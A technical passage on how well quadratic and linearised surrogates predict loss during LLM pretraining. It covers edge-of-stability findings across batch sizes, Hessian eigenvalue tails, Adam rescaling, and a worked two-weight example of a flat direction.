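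The two pretraining papers disagree about whether the edge of stability occurs at small batch sizes. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* reports that it disappears below a threshold batch size. Meterez and colleagues object that an earlier version of that work simulated at most 50 steps, too few tokens at small batch sizes for a noise-driven instability to show. They ran their own simulations for up to 10% of the token budget and found the edge at every batch size.

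A quadratic can predict a tenth of the run even though training sits at the edge of stability, mostly because the two happen at different times. Both papers find that runs leave the edge as the learning rate decays, and the long accurate stretches begin late in the decay. Before that, the surrogates fail within a few percent of the run or much sooner, and with a constant learning rate they predict poorly. Averaging the weights for the measurement may also help, because it smooths out oscillations. Adam may help too, because it can shrink its steps when gradients grow, which the frozen version cannot do. The optimistic result therefore depends on a decaying learning rate.

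Re-expanding the loss around the updated weights also helps, but only if something limits the step. In the largest-batch run by Abreu and colleagues, which had a fixed budget of 3 billion tokens, Muon took about 900 steps on each surrogate, using 120 million tokens, or 4% of the budget. A line search then shortened the resulting update when it went beyond the region where the surrogate was accurate.

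### Expansion at trained weights

At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so the quadratic model is L(w) + ½ sᵀHs. If H has a zero eigenvalue, the model is flat in the corresponding direction even if the loss is not. For example, a network with two weights, output ab and loss ½(ab − 1)² has a minimum at a = b = 1, where every entry of the Hessian is 1. The model therefore predicts no change in the loss when a rises and b falls by the same amount t. The true loss is ½t⁴, which is 0.03 at t = 0.5 and 8 at t = 2. The model also gives a loss of 0.125 to the weights a = 2, b = ½, where the true loss is zero. The true minima lie on the curve ab = 1, which the model replaces with the tangent line a + b = 2.

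The loss of a large network is nearly flat in very many directions. Meterez and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues of H and G from 1,200 matrix-vector products over 10 million tokens, enough to resolve eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest. In the tail, the i-th largest eigenvalue of G fell roughly as i^(−0.96), and that of H as i^(−0.65). The tail had the same shape at every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling.

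The two pretraining papers also report different results for the negative eigenvalues. After Adam's rescaling, Meterez and colleagues found them as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. They suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate, for which Adam divides by a number close to zero. These results are hard to reconcile with the negative-to-positive ratio of less than a tenth in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, which also measures the rescaled Hessian.

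The gradient at the final weights is not zero. For a quadratic with positive curvature, the remaining possible reduction in loss is the sum of g_i²/(2λ_i) over the eigenvectors. For the rescaled G, Meterez and colleagues found that these terms fall slowly, roughly as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2), in the part of the tail they could resolve. If a power of −0.15 held over the first 10 million directions, the 10,000 with the highest curvature would account for only 0.3% of the possible reduction. Getting the rest would require long steps in flatter directions, because the distance g_i/λ_i grows as the eigenvalues shrink, and the quadratic is least reliable over long distances.

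Ordinary training never takes that full Newton step. Starting from the final weights, the linearised surrogate stayed within tolerance for at least 9.4% of the run at every batch size. The quadratic did equally well at batch sizes of 1 and 64, but stayed within tolerance for only 5.8% of the run at 1,024.

These horizons are in tokens, whereas Sao measured distances in a tiny transformer trained to recognise digits. The median π/Δ fell from 0.031 in the first third of training to 0.008 in the last. Over the same kind of training, the step length that the Hessian suggests (2 divided by the curvature along the step) went from about 10 times too long to about 460 times too long.

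Experiments by Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggest the cause. Under cross-entropy, the sharpness falls late in training, but the first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights keep growing, so the logits become more sensitive to each step. A trained classifier can therefore have low sharpness and still tolerate only a short step.
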